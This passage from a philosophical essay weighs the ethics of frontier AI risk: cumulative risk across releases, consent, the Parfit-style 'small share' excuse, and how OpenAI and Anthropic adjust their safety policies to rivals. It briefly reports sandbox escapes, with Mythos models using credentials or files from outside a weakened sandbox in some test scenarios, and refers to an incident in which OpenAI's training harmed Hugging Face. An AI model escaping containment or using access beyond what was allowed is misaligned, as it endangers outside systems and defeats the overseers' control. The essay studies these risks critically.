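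Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by August OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its work and its largest planned training run of one type. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence that they behave as intended. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards would take more time.

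Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra spared the public whatever risk its release would have carried. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and the Hugging Face case shows that training and testing can do damage too. Häggström pointed out in 2025 that a developer's own staff have to use a model to test it, so they are the first people exposed if it is dangerously good at manipulation. A budget that counts only releases therefore leaves out the risk from training and testing.

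People may use a model billions of times after its release, so a release is also not really a single act. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, or more than fifty scenarios. That is a great improvement on Mythos 5, which did so in 39 per cent a few months earlier. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. But even a rate of one in a million would produce a thousand such events in a billion uses.

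It is fairly clear that OpenAI should pay Hugging Face for the damage. Both the culprit and the victim are known, and OpenAI chose a recognisably risky activity for its own purposes, so it is more like the driver than like B at his light switch. On Thomson's view, it infringed a claim if it caused harm, whatever precautions it took. But paying Hugging Face does nothing for everyone else whom a similar escape might have endangered.

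### Would everyone gain from the gamble?

One defence of the developers is that the gamble is good for each person who bears the risk. About 60 million people die every year, mostly from diseases and old age. A 2 per cent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. If advanced AI could prevent most deaths from disease, delaying it by a few years might lead to as many deaths as the gamble.

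This resembles Frick's argument for Vaccine 2, which offers each child better prospects despite a small risk of death. But the choice is usually between releasing a system now and releasing it later, when it may be safer, and people of different ages then have different interests. Suppose a system would give twenty extra years of life to everyone alive when it arrives, and that waiting five years would reduce the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Without the system, a 70-year-old would live another 15 years on average, with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next five. A ten-year-old would live another 70 years and will almost certainly survive the wait. Their expected remaining years are as follows:

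| | Release now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| 70-year-old | 34.3 | 32.9 |
| Ten-year-old | 88.2 | 89.6 |

The ten-year-old and the 70-year-old each stand to lose about 1.4 years of life expectancy if the other gets their way, so an ex ante contractualist would find their complaints about equally strong. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break such ties, and there are many more ten-year-olds than 70-year-olds. If waiting made the system no safer, though, the 70-year-old would lose almost two years from the delay, while the ten-year-old's life expectancy would be about the same either way. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on how much safer a delay would make the system, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

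Ex post contractualism is more favourable to early release. About 300 million people will die during a five-year wait, and those whom the system would have saved have almost a full complaint against waiting. On Steuwer's version, the worst-off person has only 2 per cent of a full complaint against releasing the system now, because there is a 98 per cent chance that it kills nobody. As with the all-or-nothing act, the theory makes a risk that everyone shares easier to justify.

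Theories of rights tend to favour waiting. Thomson thinks that we have claims not to be killed but no claims to be saved, so a developer who delays a release would not infringe any claim of the people who die in the meantime. On the High-Risk Thesis, with a threshold of one in 500,000, a 2 per cent risk is 10,000 times the threshold. A release with a one-in-a-million risk would pass, but 35 such releases would together give each person a risk of about one in 29,000, far above the threshold. McCarthy's Risk Thesis gives everyone a claim against each release, though a large enough benefit could outweigh that claim. But a 2 per cent risk of death is 20,000 times the risk that the Sunday driver imposes on Jones, so a slightly better product would not be enough.

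A developer using this defence must also count benefits and risks over the same series of releases. Nobody expects the next model by itself to add twenty years to everyone's life. If that benefit depends on 35 releases, the developer may not weigh it against the risk of one. If the developer claims the whole benefit for a single release, it can't claim it again for the next.

Some people would count benefits to beings other than humans. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarianism in AI companies, warns that someone who wants the greatest total happiness might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10 per cent of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. But such a benefit could not justify the risk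 to each person who bears it. AIs and future human generations that never come to exist have no complaint against us, so a contractualist who leaves out those generations must also leave out those AIs.

### Who has agreed?

Even if the gamble were in everyone's interests, that would not amount to consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save her life. Häggström accepts that large engineering projects cannot give each person such a veto, and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed about them. He thinks we have had no such elections. He cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs that, at least in the West, a silent majority wants to slow the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

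Polls are weak evidence of what people would decide after a proper debate, but they make it difficult for a developer to rely on hypothetical consent. The developer would have to explain why people who say they want to slow down would consent if they thought about it properly.

Aaronson replies to the demand for consent by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power or cars, and what right anyone has to take language models away from their users now. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks every new technology needs the public's permission. But the makers of the first cars did not believe their cars might kill everyone, whereas Altman and Amodei have both spoken publicly about that possibility with AI. Societies that accepted cars could also require licences, brakes and insurance after they saw what cars did, which would be impossible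 after extinction.

OpenAI now accepts part of the argument. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that "informed democratic choices" must be the basis for deciding whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human direction. Altman and Brockman also say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

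A public decision of this kind would have to be about the total risk, because an electorate that agreed to a 2 per cent risk once would not have agreed to it 35 times. Voters cannot vote every few weeks on the technical details of another model, but they could decide how much risk to accept over a decade, for what benefits, and who should have the power to stop releases when the limit is near.

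## If many agents each add a little risk, does a small share excuse each of them?

Suppose that 2,600 people each drive past Jones's house once, instead of one person driving past 2,600 times. Jones's total risk is the same 0.26 per cent. We could tell a single driver to stop after about a thousand trips, but each of these drivers makes only one. McKerlie uses the term "conspiracies" for cases in which different people perform risky acts, each below the permitted level, that together put one person at high risk. The drivers don't need to have planned anything, or even to know about each other.

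McKerlie thinks that arguing that a conspiracy infringes the victim's rights is as easy as arguing that one person's repeated acts do. But that argument would show only that Jones has a complaint, without identifying who wronged him. Suppose the limit on his total risk is one in a thousand. Each trip adds a risk of one in a million, so a thousand drivers could pass him within the limit. About 2,600 have, and nothing distinguishes the 1,600 excess drivers from the rest. A town could solve this by issuing a thousand permits. Without permits, every driver can say that their own trip added only a one-in-a-million risk.

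### The poisoned lake

Thomson discusses two people who each pour some poison into a lake, neither enough to kill the fish, but together enough to kill them. If they pour at the same time, she thinks they jointly caused the deaths, but that it would be wrong to say that either person caused them. If one poured yesterday and the other today, she thinks each of them also caused the deaths, because yesterday's pouring left the lake in a condition in which today's would be fatal.

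This difference matters if we have claims against others that they not cause us harm. Suppose the two people poured into a well instead, and harmed someone who drank from it. If they poured in turn, each infringed the drinker's claim. If they poured together, it seems that neither did, but it is hard to believe that people can avoid infringing a claim by acting at the same time. Thomson is discussing causation here and doesn't draw this conclusion. A defender of the Harm Thesis could avoid it by adding that we also have claims against people that they not *jointly* cause us harm.

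Her verdict on simultaneous pouring is doubtful anyway. Suppose that 10 grams is a fatal dose and that two people each pour in 6. If either had held back, the drinker would have swallowed only 6 grams and lived, so each of them made the difference between life and death, whatever the timing. But if a third person also pours in 6 grams, 12 would remain if any one of them had held back. Each of the three can then truthfully say that the drinker would have died anyway.

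### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known discussion of this excuse. In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each used to have one victim, and each turned a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not notice the effect of any single turn, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every one of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

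Parfit thinks the torturers are still acting wrongly. He proposes that an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This set needs a limit, since otherwise we could add any bystander's acts to it. According to Parfit, the people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. At the well, any two of the three poisoners form such a group, so each of the three belongs to one, but somebody who only watched does not.

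The main objection is that an act cannot be wrong because of harm if it makes no difference to the amount of harm. When one torturer refuses to press the button, no victim feels any better. If the others shot a torturer for refusing, he would seem to have died for nothing.

One reply is that the act probably makes a difference, or at least might. In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that if no turn of the switch affected how a victim felt, a thousand turns couldn't either, so some turns must. A torturer who adds, on average, a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims causes as much pain as one torturer did under the old method.

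The same reply applies to the well case if the poisoners can't be sure that the others will pour. Suppose the first two each have an independent 10 per cent chance of backing out. The third person's poison determines whether the victim dies if exactly one of the others pours, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. Nobody may take an 18 per cent chance of killing someone on the grounds that the victim will probably die anyway.

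This covers most real cases, because people rarely know exactly what others will do. But suppose the third person has watched the other two pour in 12 grams, and nobody can remove it. The third person's poison then cannot make a difference. Anyone who still thinks pouring it in is wrong because of the drinker's death needs something like Parfit's principle.

### Three excuses

"My share is tiny" is a poor excuse because a small share of a large harm can still be a large harm. Suppose a thousand factories cause 2,000 deaths a year. Each is responsible for only a thousandth of the total, but closing one would save two lives a year. If ten factories together caused one death a year, each would have a much larger share but do much less harm. The drivers who pass Jones once have a better excuse, because the risk each adds is small in itself as well as a small part of the total.

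The excuse that "it would happen anyway" is harder to assess, because what other people will do sometimes matters. In another of Parfit's examples, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people have to stand on a platform to raise them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you leave, somebody else will take your place. You should leave, because then 110 people will live instead of 100. You would be making a mistake if you stayed on the grounds that your share of the rescue would be 25 lives.

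But the reason for leaving the platform is that you can save ten more people, whereas the third poisoner saves nobody by joining in. Even if a harm would happen anyway, that is no reason to take part in it.

An agent has a reason to take a risky job if someone worse would otherwise do it. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent risk of killing its neighbours if Adams runs it, and a 3 per cent risk if Brown does. If Brown will get the job unless Adams takes it, Adams cuts the neighbours' risk by two-thirds by accepting. The neighbours should want Adams to accept even if they think the plant ought to close. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist, can take a job developing weapons that will otherwise go to someone more enthusiastic. Williams denied that this settles the matter, because George is being asked to do work he deeply opposes. That may be a good reason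 for George to refuse, but refusing does little to protect the people the weapons may kill.

The excuse depends heavily on what would happen if Adams declined. If there is only a one-in-four chance that Brown would take the job, and the plant would otherwise close, the neighbours' risk is 0.75 per cent if Adams declines, which is lower than if she accepts. If Brown will run a plant whatever Adams does, Adams raises the total risk from 3 per cent to almost 4 per cent by opening another. Brown may also sincerely believe that Adams is the careless one, and if each opens a plant to keep the other out, the neighbours end up with two plants.

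### Five developers

The *marginal risk* of an act is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, given what others are doing. Suppose five companies are trying to build AI systems at a new level of capability. There is a 20 per cent chance that systems at this level will kill everyone, whoever builds them, and each company has an independent 90 per cent chance of reaching it. If only one company tried, the risk would be 18 per cent. With all five, it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.1^5), or just under 20 per cent. If one company dropped out, the others would almost certainly get there without it, so the marginal risk of each is only

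0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 0.000018,

or 0.0018 per cent. The five marginal risks add up to 0.009 per cent, although the companies together create a risk of 20 per cent. So we can't divide responsibility for the total by asking what each company adds to what the others are doing. Dividing it equally would give each of them 4 per cent.

A marginal risk of 0.0018 per cent still means 144,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. But a company could easily make up for it. If its safety research reduced the risk from everyone's systems from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent, it would prevent more than fifty times as many expected deaths.

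The result is very different if each company's system carries a separate danger. The table compares the first example with one in which each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

| | Total risk | Total if one company stops | Marginal risk of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One danger that any company could set off | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0018% |
| A separate danger from each company's system | 22.6% | 18.5% | 4.1% |

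The threat determines which row applies. If people can already get instructions for making a particular weapon from a rival's model, a second model that provides the same instructions may add little risk. But if the worry is that a company will lose control of its own system, the fact that a rival may lose control of another one is no excuse.

### Clauses about rivals

Two leading developers have safety rules that take rivals' behaviour into account. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025)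 reported that this clause drew criticism.

These conditions are better than none, but being safer than a careless rival is a low standard. Suppose five companies each impose an independent 0.2 per cent risk, for a combined risk of 1 per cent. One then relaxes its safeguards, raising its risk to 2 per cent. If the other four keep their safeguards, the combined risk is 2.8 per cent. If those four relax theirs until each imposes a 1.8 per cent risk, each is still safer than the first company, but the combined risk is 8.9 per cent.

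An honest check of the overall risk ought to prevent this, because the first company to follow would add about 1.6 percentage points. The check is much weaker when any company could set off the catastrophe. Each of the five companies with a marginal risk of 0.0018 per cent could truthfully report that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

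Anthropic's reason is what it calls a "collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. If one of them paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the most careless developers would set the pace, and the responsible one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

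Anthropic's policy is more open about marginal risk than OpenAI's clause. If Anthropic relies partly on its low marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with its rivals' models, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

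But it defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Any one company may well be unable to avoid the risks from the other four, but the five companies could avoid all of these risks by stopping together.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot show that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. If all five companies made only the second promise, one careless company would release the other four from it.

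Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which companies that loosen their commitments speed up development, which gives others a reason to loosen theirs. Anthropic could reply that a company that keeps its commitments and falls behind no longer slows anyone down. Both claims can be true, but a company that considers only its rivals' current behavior will miss how its own decision changes what they do next.

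### Should anyone take part?

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described how people there used the replacement argument. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he said that they understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that it would require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available.

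In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first", and they accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Six days later, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories. Some want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up, so they can't all object to the race itself.

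"Quietly" is unfair to the February decision, which Anthropic (2026) announced in a public post. The charge of racing is more serious. A company that is only keeping up with reckless rivals can say that they set the pace, but this defence is much less convincing from a company in the lead. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark accusing Anthropic of boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". If he is right, Anthropic is adding to the pressure that it gives as its reason for not stopping.

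In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the employees, Bengio (2026), a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects the arguments that the United States must get ahead of China and that each American company must get ahead of the others. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely. If he is right, "someone worse would do it" is a much weaker excuse, because the better developer would also be too dangerous. The excuse still has some force, just as a 1 per cent risk from Adams may be unacceptable and still be better than a 3 per cent risk from Brown.

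Bengio grants that people have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. People who leave could go to LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice. In a November 2025 essay, he explained why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thought this kind of technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because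 he expected to do more good than harm there.

Carlsmith's position is consistent, because whether a company should be doing something and whether a particular person should work there are different questions. Adams can think the plant should close and still be right to run it. But a respected safety researcher may also make a company more attractive to recruits and investors, which is part of the signatories' complaint.

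The replacement argument can also favour leaving protective work. If Anthropic could fill a safety post with somebody almost as good, the person who holds it adds little by staying. Like the fourth rescuer on the platform, that person should leave if there is more useful work elsewhere. The claim that someone else would do the job therefore excuses dangerous work but also weakens the case for staying in protective work, which is strongest for people who would be hard to replace.

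The companies reply that they have been trying to change the conditions of the race. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. These efforts are relevant to whether the companies are doing their part to end the race, but they don't show that it is permissible for them to keep racing in the meantime.

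### A duty to seek agreement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). His statement is about what companies are willing to do, and does not prove that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

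A company that stops alone might persuade others to stop. Suppose one of the five companies that together create a 20 per cent risk paused, and this had a 10 per cent chance of getting the other four to stop too. The pause would reduce the total risk by about 2 percentage points, over a thousand times the company's marginal risk. But if the company could carry on and do safety research that reduced the total from 20 to 19 per cent, pausing would be better only if the chance of persuading the others was above 5 per cent. Anthropic and its critics may disagree about both the chance of persuading others and how much the research would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured either.

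There is some evidence that companies influence each other. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI has also said it has talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing. This shows that the companies can coordinate their statements, but not yet that they can coordinate their training runs, because endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one.

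Even if no developer can reduce the total risk much on its own, each has a duty to seek an agreement that would. Donald Regan defended a general principle of this kind in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), arguing that each person should cooperate with whoever else is willing, to produce the best results possible given what those who won't cooperate do. A developer that follows this principle can't just assume that its rivals' plans are fixed. It has to find out which of them would stop if it did, and offer to stop if they do.

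The duty also applies to lobbying. A company that continues only because its rivals would overtake it should welcome a rule that stops all of them. If it opposes such a rule, the race was not its only reason for continuing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the Center for AI Safety's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz reports a critic's similar complaint about a draft federal bill from Anthropic, along with Amodei's reply, which cites the company's support for California's AI safety law and for export controls. A company can have good reasons to oppose a badly written bill, but it then owes the public a better proposal that would also bind the company itself.

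Seeking agreement does not by itself make the risk permissible. If each company's system carries a separate danger, a company can reduce the total by holding back its own system, whether or not others join it, so it is still subject to whatever limit applies to its own releases. A company can do little by stopping only if any of several companies could set off the same danger. The July signatories said that the world lacks the technical tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and even a company in that position can help to develop them. It can work on ways for outsiders to check what it is training, and let them use these on its own systems, before any rival agrees to do the same.
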